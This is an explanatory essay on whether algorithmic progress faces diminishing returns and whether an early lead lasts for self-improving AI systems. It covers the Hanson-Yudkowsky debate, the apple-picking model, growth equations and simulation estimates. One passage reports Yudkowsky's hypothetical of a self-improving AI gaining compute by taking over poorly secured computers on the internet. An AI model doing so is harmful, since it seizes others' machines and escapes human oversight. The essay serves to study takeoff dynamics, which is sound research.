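# Diminishing returns to algorithmic progress, and whether early gains last for self-improving AI systems

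## The question and the ideas it needs

AI systems improve partly because developers spend more on computing power and partly because researchers find better ways to use it. AI systems now do some of that research, so they help build their successors. If a system starts improving itself early, does its advantage over rivals last? And does each round of improvement come as quickly as the one before, or do the gains shrink as good ideas run out?

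The idea behind both dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit Good's implicit step that the process can repeat, with one AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better at AI research than its maker. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed Good's argument. Its critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, hold that diminishing returns or other basic constraints would stop such a process from running away (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

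Whether a lead lasts is a separate question from whether the pace of progress lasts, though people often treat them as one. Suppose one laboratory needs half as much computation as its rival for any given result. If both then run out of ideas, the twofold lead lasts indefinitely even though neither is improving. If instead both keep improving quickly and the rival copies every advance within weeks, the lead disappears while the pace continues.

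The pace of progress affects how large an advantage a head start gives. If efficiency doubles every year, a laboratory one year ahead has a twofold advantage. If a doubling takes four years, the same lead gives an advantage of about 19%, and if it takes three months, the advantage is sixteenfold. Falling returns would therefore shrink the advantage from a head start and acceleration would increase it, provided the rivals stay a year behind.

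### Better methods and more compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them or test research ideas. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods, code or data that gives the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same amount. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute to reach some score on a test. A year later, researchers have cleaner training data, a better training procedure and code that wastes less of the chips' time, and they can reach the same score with 50 units. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fall from 100 units to 50 counts as a doubling.

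A developer can also get a better model by keeping the old method and using 200 units of compute instead of 100, but then has to pay for the extra 100 units again next time. The effects of compute and better methods roughly multiply, so 100 units with the new method train about as good a model as 200 with the old. The developer can use the new method to train an equally good model with less compute or a better model with the same compute.

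Algorithmic progress can't be fully separated from growth in compute, because some methods bring large gains only at large scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Its gains are large when training compute is high and relatively small when compute is low. Part of the past progress credited to better algorithms may therefore have depended on the chips developers were buying at the same time. The same researchers might have achieved less if compute had stayed flat.

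It also matters whether an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed to run a model or to train one. If a model takes less compute to run, the same chips can run more copies at once, and if those copies do research, the research workforce grows immediately. If a model takes less compute to train, the developer can train a more capable one with the same compute, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues say they don't know how a single measure of progress should weigh the two kinds of saving.

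### Who is improving what

A self-improving system is an AI system that improves itself or its successor, with the improved system then doing the next round of that work. The definition covers both a program that edits its own files and an AI system that builds a new model from scratch, and it allows for human involvement. The more common term, "recursive self-improvement", is of little use unless defined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in a research note that some writers use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to later models, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for improvement without human involvement.

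An AI system may suggest a better training method in an afternoon, but the method brings no improvement until people or AI systems have tested it, used it to train a successor and put that successor to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore models the whole research and development system, which is more like a company than a single program rewriting itself, and includes an explicit delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that results.

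The research ecosystem consists of the laboratories, companies, academics and open-source developers who search for improvements and learn from one another's results, along with the AI tools they use. A newcomer is a system or project that begins improving itself after this ecosystem has spent a long time searching for the same improvements. In the example above, a newcomer that rediscovers how to get from 100 units to 50 gains no advantage over its rivals, who already train with 50. To pull ahead quickly, it needs an overhang, which is a stock of improvements within reach that nobody has made yet.

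Catch-up progress is the fall in the cost of reaching a level of capability that someone else has already reached. A laboratory that matches last year's best model for a tenth of the money has made a lot of catch-up progress, but it knew the goal was reachable and may have had the leader's published methods to work from. The cost of matching existing models can therefore fall steeply while the best models improve slowly.

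### Why the next gain costs more

One source of diminishing returns is that ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement needs more research effort than the last. Researchers try the easy and obvious ideas early, and those that remain are obscure, fiddly, or testable only with a large experiment. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labor over time. A discovery can also make the next one easier, and Cunningham and colleagues' basic model allows for either effect. They interpret the evidence from traditional industries as showing that, on balance, ideas get harder to find.

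The other source of diminishing returns is duplicated effort. When many researchers work at the same time, some of them find the same things, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Some work also has to happen in order, and adding researchers doesn't speed it up. Duplication depends on how many researchers are working at once, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how much they have already found. A small team that has worked for decades can therefore face very hard problems with little duplication. An automated workforce of millions could face both problems, and the standard economic models may be unreliable at that scale. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked those models against growth of a few percent a year, far below anything an intelligence explosion would involve.

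Economists combine the two effects in one number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If research is fully automated and nothing else limits it, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. The threshold is 1 because doubling efficiency lets the same chips support twice as much automated research.

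That conclusion depends heavily on there being "no other limit", but AI research requires experiments, which use chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if research labor and compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, self-improvement stalls once compute runs short, however many AI researchers there are. Data can also run short, and a long training run takes months. Progress can therefore stall while plenty of good ideas remain, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that ideas have run out.

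### A jump, a faster trend, an acceleration

A one-off gain permanently raises the level of efficiency but only temporarily raises its growth rate. Suppose a laboratory's efficiency doubles every year, and an AI tool gives it one extra doubling and then nothing more. The laboratory remains twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but its next doubling takes a year again.

Now suppose the tool raises the rate of progress once and the rate then stays constant, with efficiency doubling every six months instead of every year. After three years, the laboratory would have made six doublings instead of three, a 64-fold improvement rather than an eightfold one.

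In a self-sustaining acceleration, each gain shortens the wait for the next. For example, the first doubling might take twelve months, the next nine, and the third less than seven, even though the laboratory has hired nobody and bought no chips. If better software alone drives the process, with compute and human staff fixed, this is a software intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes in its definition that the growth rate must keep rising, which excludes a temporary rise or one that settles at a new constant rate. Mathematically, if each doubling took a quarter less time than the last, an infinite amount of progress would fit into four years. Physical and computational limits make that impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, and the dispute is over how much progress happens before it does.

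Steady growth is the most fragile of these cases. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, with outside inputs fixed, growth stays constant only if returns are at an exact threshold. If returns are slightly weaker, growth dies out, and if they are slightly stronger, it accelerates. Where ideas are getting harder to find, keeping a steady pace takes ever more research effort. So a tool that doubles every researcher's output once, and then improves no further, speeds up progress only temporarily. The laboratory reaches a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its growth rate drifts back to what it was.

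A real acceleration can also end early. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts. Suppose a training run costs 100 units, 50 for each of two necessary steps, and an AI system is good at improving only one of them. Repeatedly halving the cost of that step lowers the total to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, but never below 50. Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. A spurt may also be narrow, with AI systems getting steadily better at optimizing algorithms but hardly better at most other work.

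Soon after a change in AI progress, a one-off jump, a faster trend and the start of an acceleration can look much the same in real data. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, compared reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, with models that do not. On three of its four measures, the reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves fitted individual measures about as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

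### Where things stand, and what the evidence can measure

At the leading developers, AI systems now write most of the code and people still direct the research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude writes much of the code and engineers direct and review it. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an outside review by METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

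Historical measurements of algorithmic progress show how much less compute is needed each year to get the same result. They can't be used alone to tell whether returns are falling, because the number of researchers was also growing. If ideas were getting harder to find, keeping up a steady pace would take more and more people. Statistical estimates of r try to correct for this by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Their weak point is the measure of effort, because outsiders don't have the companies' accounts and rely on stand-ins such as the number of people publishing in a field.

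Public contests to solve a fixed problem with less computation are closer to a controlled test. Every record is dated, so observers can see successive gains shrink, although a single problem may have a limit on improvement that the wider field lacks. Experiments with self-improving systems can show whether the tenth round of improvement adds as much as the first, but usually at a much smaller scale than that of a frontier laboratory.

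Only the developers' own records can show what AI contributes to frontier research, and these are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cautioned that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. The records are even harder to check. For example, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

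Little of this shows whether a lead lasts. A more direct measure is how long rivals take to match the leader's new results, and whether that time is growing or shrinking. This measure can still mislead, because a rival may match the leader's score on a test without matching its underlying capability.

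## The argument that existing researchers take the easy gains first

If the research ecosystem has already found most of what is easy to find, a newcomer's first rounds of self-improvement bring small gains, and it has no quick way to pull ahead. The argument has four premises:

1. Improvements differ in difficulty.
2. Searchers take the easy ones first, because those cost the least for what they return.
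3. Methods spread. Once one laboratory has an improvement, others copy it, buy it or rediscover it.
4. The newcomer finds the same things easy and the same things hard as everybody else does.

If all four hold, most of the gains left for the newcomer are hard to achieve. This limits its lead over its rivals, though the field as a whole could still speed up. Most disagreement has been over whether methods spread and whether a new kind of system would find the same things hard.

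### The 2008 debate and what came after

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether a single AI project could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools in private, uses the improved tools to make still better ones, and emerges only when it can undercut most industries.

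The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have changed the outcome. He wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

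Hanson's argument was about where improvements come from, and it would hold even if many easy ones remained. Yudkowsky, not Hanson, stated the premise about easy gains, and he did so to mock it. He imagined someone claiming that an intelligent designer takes "all the easy wins first" and then gets stuck on the hard ones. He called this a fairy tale and asked why the easy wins should run out at or below the human level instead of far above it.

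He had in mind a single designer using up its own opportunities, whereas the newcomer in the argument above arrives after other people have used up theirs. His question still applies, because human researchers may have taken the gains that are easy for them and left all the gains that are easy for a smarter system.

Yudkowsky also described in detail what he guessed was Hanson's view, and warned that he might be misrepresenting it. In this picture, many AI systems, each good at a few things, trade knowledge and skills widely. No single system could drive progress alone, and the economy accelerates as a whole.

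Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with whichever AI system made them. He reasoned that two systems seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, in effect in different languages. Systems with different designs would find it even harder to exchange what they had learned, and a change to one system's code wouldn't fit another's.

Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins", where he quoted Yudkowsky's version of the scenario and disputed the reason for ruling it out. He argued that new technologies start with many incompatible designs and later become standardized, and that loners who start from scratch seldom beat established groups whose shared standards let improvements build up. On methods, at least, later developments have supported Hanson. Most current language models use the transformer design, so a training trick that works for one laboratory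 has a fair chance of working for another.

The sharing scenario still isn't safe for people. Yudkowsky granted it for the sake of argument and said that humans would be left behind anyway, because nobody can install the improvements in a human brain. Sharing methods may keep one AI system from getting far ahead of the others, but it does little to help humans keep up.

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) arranged the rival positions by k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. Yudkowsky used it as a metaphor for the return on using one improvement to find the next.

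With k below 1, the process dies out. He illustrated this with a simple case of the newcomer argument, in which an artificial copy of the mathematician John von Neumann does much less interesting work than the original because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. He also gave a mathematical version, in which w units of work improve the system by only log(w). With 1,000 units, the gain is about 6.908. If the system reinvests that gain, the total gain rises to about 6.915, and after that it barely changes.

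With k slightly above 1, AI progress comes mostly from the world economy, and no single AI system contributes more than a tiny fraction. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. Even if ideas haven't run out, one system fails to pull ahead because everyone else combined does far more research. With k well above 1, an AI system reinvests its gains in more hardware, faster processing and better basic algorithms, which humans have never been able to do with their own brains.

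In two later works, a powerful self-improving AI would enter a field that already uses AI for research. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before there is an AI system that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. By the time the great one arrived, mediocre systems would already have sped up research. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes AI progress as the step-by-step automation of research and development tasks. AI still helps to improve AI, but this happens across a whole development process that includes people and many AI services, so no single system has to rewrite itself. A powerful self-improving agent that arrived late would face competitors who already had many of its capabilities.

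### Apples at different heights

The fullest attempt to turn the low-hanging fruit metaphor into a model comes from two METR researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, slowly. An AI agent (a system that works through a task on its own) picks faster for the same money but can only reach up to a certain height. In the simplest version the share of apples still on the tree is:

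remaining = λ · e^(−pH − qA) + (1 − λ) · e^(−pH)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on human and agent effort, and p and q are the rates at which people and the agent, respectively, find unpicked apples. Both people and the agent work on the lower apples, but only people work on the upper ones, so spending more on the agent doesn't shrink the second term.

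The agent's returns fall quickly in an invented example where it can reach 60% of the apples. With each week's budget, people find roughly 10% of the apples that remain. For the same money, the agent searches its part of the tree ten times as fast. Starting from a full tree, the agent picks 38% of all the apples with its first week's budget, 14% with its second, 5% with its third and 2% with its fourth. People starting from a full tree pick under 10% in their first week, but their total passes the agent's a little after the ninth week and continues to grow.

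Cunningham and Shetty propose to measure agents by that crossing point, the amount of spending at which a person and an agent would have made equal progress. They express the agent's ability as that much human work. The agent above is worth about nine weeks of human work. A second agent of the same kind adds almost nothing, because it can reach only the same 60%, while another nine weeks of human work would bring the total to 84%.

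The cheapest plan is to spend on the agent until another dollar spent on it would bring no more improvement than a dollar spent on people, and then switch to people. With these numbers, the switch comes after about 2.6 weeks' worth of spending. People then remove the same proportion of what remains each week as they did before the agent, so the agent provides a one-time improvement to the algorithm without changing the rate of human progress.

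The next generation of model is a taller agent, and it brings another jump of the same kind. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, since developers release models often, AI also helps people do their own research, and human discoveries open up new work for agents. The usual theoretical models of AI research instead predict a lasting acceleration. They assume that AI either multiplies what each researcher produces or replaces researchers, and they describe the field's progress with a single number. Cunningham and Shetty use two numbers, one for the high apples remaining and one for the low apples remaining, so two laboratories with equally efficient algorithms can have very different opportunities for further progress.

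Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of how capable real agents were at work on frontier algorithms as of March 2026. One passage of their note equates agents' ability with about one week of professional work, and another with around a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. For the one-week figure, they cite one researcher's tentative judgment about a single task. Both estimates are rough, and under their model they go out of date with each new generation of agents.

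The starting point also matters, because an agent can improve code that only people have tuned much more than code that other agents have already tuned. An agent's score on a problem that no other agent has tried will therefore overstate what it can add to a field full of similar agents.

AI systems have already produced real gains. Google reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important routine in the training of its Gemini models by 23%, and that a better scheduling rule it found recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used an agent to improve the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried some 700 changes, and about 20 of them together cut training time by roughly 11%. Most of these were small changes to settings, and Karpathy said he hadn't found them himself, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking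 research.

The evidence that returns then fall sharply is weaker. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly the expected pattern on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where agents are quicker at first and people are ahead later. Much of the other evidence is remarks by practitioners and benchmark reports that agents' speedups are shallow. None of it follows one agent working on a production model until the agent stops finding improvements. The apple-picking model also can't be used to predict how high a given agent will reach, because it defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick.

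Cunningham and Shetty also mention two simplifications in the model: agents search at random among the apples they can reach, and the compute that experiments use is ignored. They suspect that agents will make the most progress where ideas take little compute to test, as with prompting, and the least in the main training of large models, where it takes a lot of time and compute to find out whether a change works at scale.

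### Equal reach and slightly greater reach

The example in this part uses invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible improvements, ranked from easiest to hardest, and each raises efficiency by 1%. The field, including its AI tools, can find the easiest 600 with reasonable effort and has found 570 of them. Two newcomers start from the field's published methods.

| | Reach equal to the field's | Slightly greater reach |
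|---|---|---|
| Improvements within reach | 600 | 650 |
| Already found by others | 570 | 570 |
| Left to collect | 30 | 80 |
| Efficiency compared with the field | 1.35 times | 2.2 times |

A newcomer with a reach of 600 would have raised efficiency about 390-fold if nobody had searched before, but after the field's search it adds only 35%. A newcomer with a reach 8% greater more than doubles efficiency, because the field has found none of the 50 improvements just above its limit. The size of this advantage depends on how many improvements lie just above the limit. If there were 5 instead of 50, the newcomer with the greater reach would end up only 1.42 times as efficient as the field, compared with 1.35 times for the other newcomer.

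Whether the taller newcomer can keep going depends on how much further its gains let the next version reach. In Cunningham and Shetty's second model, which they call a proof of concept, the agent's height grows in proportion to the apples harvested so far, above some minimum. When agents work alone, progress sustains itself only if f × β is greater than 1, where f is the density of apples at the agent's current height and β is the height that each harvested apple adds.

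If f × β is 0.8, the 50 extra steps of reach in the example lead to 40 more in the next round and 32 in the round after that, and the total approaches 250. If f × β is 1.2, they lead to 60 and then 72, and each round adds more than the last for as long as the tree stays that dense.

In the same equations, suppose people have already taken a share h of the apples above the agent's head. Each extra step of reach then exposes only 1 − h times as many new apples, so the condition for the process to sustain itself becomes (1 − h) × f × β > 1. If f × β is 1.2 and people have picked half the apples, the product falls to 0.6, and a process that would have sustained itself dies out. The earlier picking has also made the agent taller at the start, so it has less to gain from growing further.

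### Where the premises could fail

A newcomer might think differently from everyone who came before. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to someone without a visual cortex trying to paint pixel by pixel. He also thought that one mind that had read every paper in a field could make connections between them that a thousand scientists talking to each other can't. In the example, such a system might have a reach of 900 instead of 650.

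The natural reply is Christiano's point that weaker versions of the same kind of mind will probably come first, and other people will use them to take the easier gains. A result from January 2026 fits this, though it is only one case. A method called TTT-Discover produced a chip routine at least 15% faster than the best human versions. Cunningham and Shetty report that the experts who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed better". The reply is much weaker if a single developer makes a big jump in capability and keeps the system to itself.

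Another worry is that past research can create an overhang, a stock of gains that nobody can use yet, as well as using up the easy gains as the premises assume. Ideas and hardware may be of little use until some missing component arrives, then become useful all at once. Yudkowsky's example was computer chips, which run millions of times faster than neurons fire. In 2008 nobody knew how to use that speed for general thinking, so getting AI right could have produced a sudden jump in capability.

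He also pointed to humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have broadly similar anatomy but whose achievements differ greatly. He suggested that a few final changes may have made the difference, but called this only a light suggestion, because five million years is also enough time for a long cascade of changes with the same visible result. Christiano questioned the comparison because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so there is less reason to expect a great gap between one system and the next.

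Hanson answers that innovation seldom comes in big lumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he cited research finding that most innovation consists of many small advances and a few larger ones. He recalled a historical record of the best locomotive at each date, in which even the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. A big idea also usually needs many small ones around it before it works, which makes progress smoother still. Christiano likewise thought large jumps from a final insight were historically uncommon, and saw no special reason for AI to be an exception.

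This is decent evidence about typical innovations but weaker evidence about rare, large ones, and a newcomer needs only one of those. Part of Hanson's case rests on citation counts, which track attention more than performance. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was a fairly large single advance, though no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He also said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

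Yudkowsky also considered another kind of windfall, in which a slowly improving AI system suddenly gains far more computing power, for instance by taking over poorly secured computers on the internet. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make such a system improve only ten times as fast, which is still a large change. This speedup wouldn't require ideas that existing researchers hadn't already used. But rivals could rent more chips too, so a lasting advantage would have to come from theft or from money the others don't have.

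Secrecy is a more ordinary reason the argument can fail, and it can hurt a newcomer as easily as help it. If the leading laboratories hide their methods, an outsider starts well behind them, and its rapid early gains are only catch-up progress. If the newcomer hides its own methods, it keeps its lead until someone else discovers them. Rivals who also start with the easiest problems should soon make the easy discoveries. Secrecy therefore best protects the hard ones, which the argument implies will come slowly.

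Researchers also make some hard discoveries public immediately. Participants in a public contest developed Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, in October 2024. Cunningham and Shetty note that several developers of very large models have since adopted it and that it is now part of PyTorch, a standard software library. But in 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that competitors share less when they think they are racing for a single enormous prize, so past openness may be a poor guide to how much they will share near the end of such a race.

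A new architecture, meaning a new basic design for AI systems, could give whoever has it a new set of easy gains, and much of the field's work on tuning the old design may then count for little. In a later post, *AI Architecture*, Hanson observed that AI developers repeatedly start over with new architectures instead of building on old ones. He defined a self-improving AI as one that is good at searching for architectures, and said that whether its descendants improved rapidly would depend on how good it was and how hard the search was.

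He again cited the past record as his reason for expecting no sudden break. He judged that recent advances, including large language models, were within the usual range for how often new architectures arrive and how much they add. He did not measure this, but the same post proposes a dataset that would help test it. A simpler reply is that once a new design leaks or is published, the whole field can start on its easy gains, so the inventor's head start is limited to the gains it has already made. Some of the old work also carries over, since cleaner training data is useful to almost any design.

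### What to look for

Some of these conditions are observable. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and shrinks when information leaks and competitors share standards. At the origin of life, one form of life eliminated all the others. Farming and industry left competitors much less unequal, and Hanson thought leaks were the main reason. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round, which matters more now that AI systems do research.

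The most direct test of a new system's reach is to give it code that the field's best agents have already tuned. If it adds about as much as one more copy of an existing agent would, the fourth premise holds for that problem. If it quickly finds large gains that the others missed, the premise fails there. A trial on untouched code wouldn't distinguish these cases, because a system with ordinary reach would also do well.

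When laboratories that have not seen each other's work keep arriving at the same method within months, secrecy delays rivals only by those months. A method that rivals know exists but still can't reproduce after years of trying would count against the argument. Researchers can look for overhangs by measuring how much of the total gain comes from the few largest improvements, and by checking whether old ideas that once failed suddenly start to work after some new component appears. They can also check how much of the earlier tuning still helps after a change of architecture.

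The argument also counts AI tools as part of the field, which is fair only while the field can use tools about as good as the new AI system. If a developer keeps its strongest system for its own research, and that system is much more capable than anything available outside, then nobody else has taken the gains that require such a system. The longer the system stays private, the more of these gains the developer can find before anyone else starts looking.

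## Growth models of self-improvement under falling returns

In the apple-picking model, agents working alone keep making progress only if each harvest raises their reach by enough. Most growth models of self-improvement have a similar condition but leave out individual improvements. They relate two quantities, the effort that goes into research and the level the software has reached, usually with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

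dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the software, measured as algorithmic efficiency. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort, which can be as simple as the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant that sets how much they achieve at the start. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, and is 1 if there is none. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers are only about 1.5 times as fast. The last symbol, β, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. (In the apple-picking model, λ and β had other meanings.)

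Dividing both sides by A gives growth as a proportion of the current level:

growth rate = δ · E^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. This is how the model represents the newcomer argument. Once the field has raised A from 1 to 8, a team of fixed size improves the software at one-eighth of the rate it could have at the start.

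When human researchers do the work, their number has to keep growing to keep A growing at a steady rate. If research effort E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, where the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

Full automation ties effort to the software itself. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so E = c · A, where c depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

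growth rate = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Every gain in A raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. Since r = λ/β, progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

The model includes the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord therefore says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it describes a "labour explosion", and he treats it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

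### What r does to a run of doublings

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes 8 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 1.23 times if r is 0.7 and 0.81 times if r is 1.3.

| Doubling | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 8 |
| 2nd | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| 3rd | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| 4th | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| 5th | 18.4 | 3.5 |
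| 21st | 512 | 0.125 |

With r at 0.7, progress never stops, but the 21st doubling takes about 43 years, compared with about four days when r is 1.3. At r = 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the model goes through infinitely many doublings in a finite time, 8 ÷ (1 − 0.812), or about 43 months.

If β is 1, the example's r of 1.3 requires λ to be 1.3, which is unrealistic because it would mean that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.46, r is still 1.3, but each doubling takes 0.91 times as long as the last, and the model reaches its limit after about 87 months instead of 43. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β.

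The value of r also affects how large an efficiency advantage a head start gives. Suppose a second laboratory follows the same path eight months behind and copies nothing. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is twice as efficient as the follower. If r is 0.7, the leader is only about 1.3 times as efficient after five doublings, which take a little over five years. If r is 1.3 (with β at 1), it is about 21 times as efficient after ten doublings, which take just over three years.

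### Why the run has to end

No real process can go through infinitely many doublings. Software efficiency has a limit, since no program will make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top expert. Time becomes a problem well before that limit. In the example with r at 1.3, all the experiments and the training of a new model for the 31st doubling would have to fit into about 11 hours.

The equation permits this because it assumes every small gain feeds back into research immediately, without waiting for a successor system. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. He shows that unlimited progress by a fixed date requires infinitely many cycles, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite.

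In a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed. The rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years, and speed becomes infinite at the end of them. If the rounds instead took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, they would also keep getting shorter, but their total length would grow without limit. Speed would then not become infinite at any date, however large the gain per round. The same is true if rounds have a minimum length, though growth may still be faster than exponential.

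In the example, the 11th doubling takes exactly one month. If no developer can complete a round in less than a month and each round doubles efficiency once, the acceleration ends after ten doublings, about 37 months in, and efficiency then doubles every month. Ord finds a similar path plausible. Efficiency would grow at human speed at first, then faster as automation shortens the loop, then at a steady and very fast machine speed, and would finally plateau as the software approaches its limits. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

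His analysis also limits what anyone can infer from early data. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue in the same pattern forever without the total becoming infinite, even though it looks like the start of a runaway process. A claim that AI progress is accelerating may also depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of winning, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds.

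### A temporary speed-up when r is below 1

Automation can bring a great deal of extra progress even if returns are too weak to sustain it. Suppose a laboratory with a growing human staff doubles its efficiency every 12 months. AI then takes over all the research, which immediately raises research effort tenfold. If β is 1 and r is 0.7, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, so the next doubling takes 2.4 months.

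Each doubling after that takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. The laboratory makes eight doublings, a 256-fold gain, in about 44 months. At the old pace it would have made fewer than four, a gain of about 13-fold. The ninth doubling takes almost 13 months, so progress is then slower than it was before automation, but the laboratory is still about 20 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

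The size of this effect depends heavily on how suddenly effort rises. If weaker AI tools had already raised effort fivefold over the previous few years, the final step to full automation would only double it. Part of the 256-fold gain would then have come earlier, and everyone with access to those tools could have shared in it.

### A simulation with three main unknowns

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden combine the initial jump, the returns and the ceiling in one simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute stays fixed from then on.

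With 900 times as much research labor, the company makes progress about 15 times as fast in Forethought's version of the equation, which gives labor and compute for experiments half the weight each. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers adds only another factor of 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Estimates based on researchers' survey answers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made some of the easy gains.

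They guessed a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, which already allows for the lack of new chips. They assumed that software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limit. They based this on guesses about how much more compute AI training would need than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and how far the brain itself falls short of the best possible learner. They call this a massive uncertainty. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

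The results give about a 60% chance that one year would bring at least three years of AI progress at recent rates, and about a 20% chance that it would bring ten years' worth.

The three-year result depends mostly on the initial jump in the pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have each driven half of recent AI progress, so making software progress eight times as fast gives four years of AI progress in one year, even if the pace never rises again. At their median values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. Fitting ten years of progress into one usually requires a distant limit and returns that stay high for much longer.

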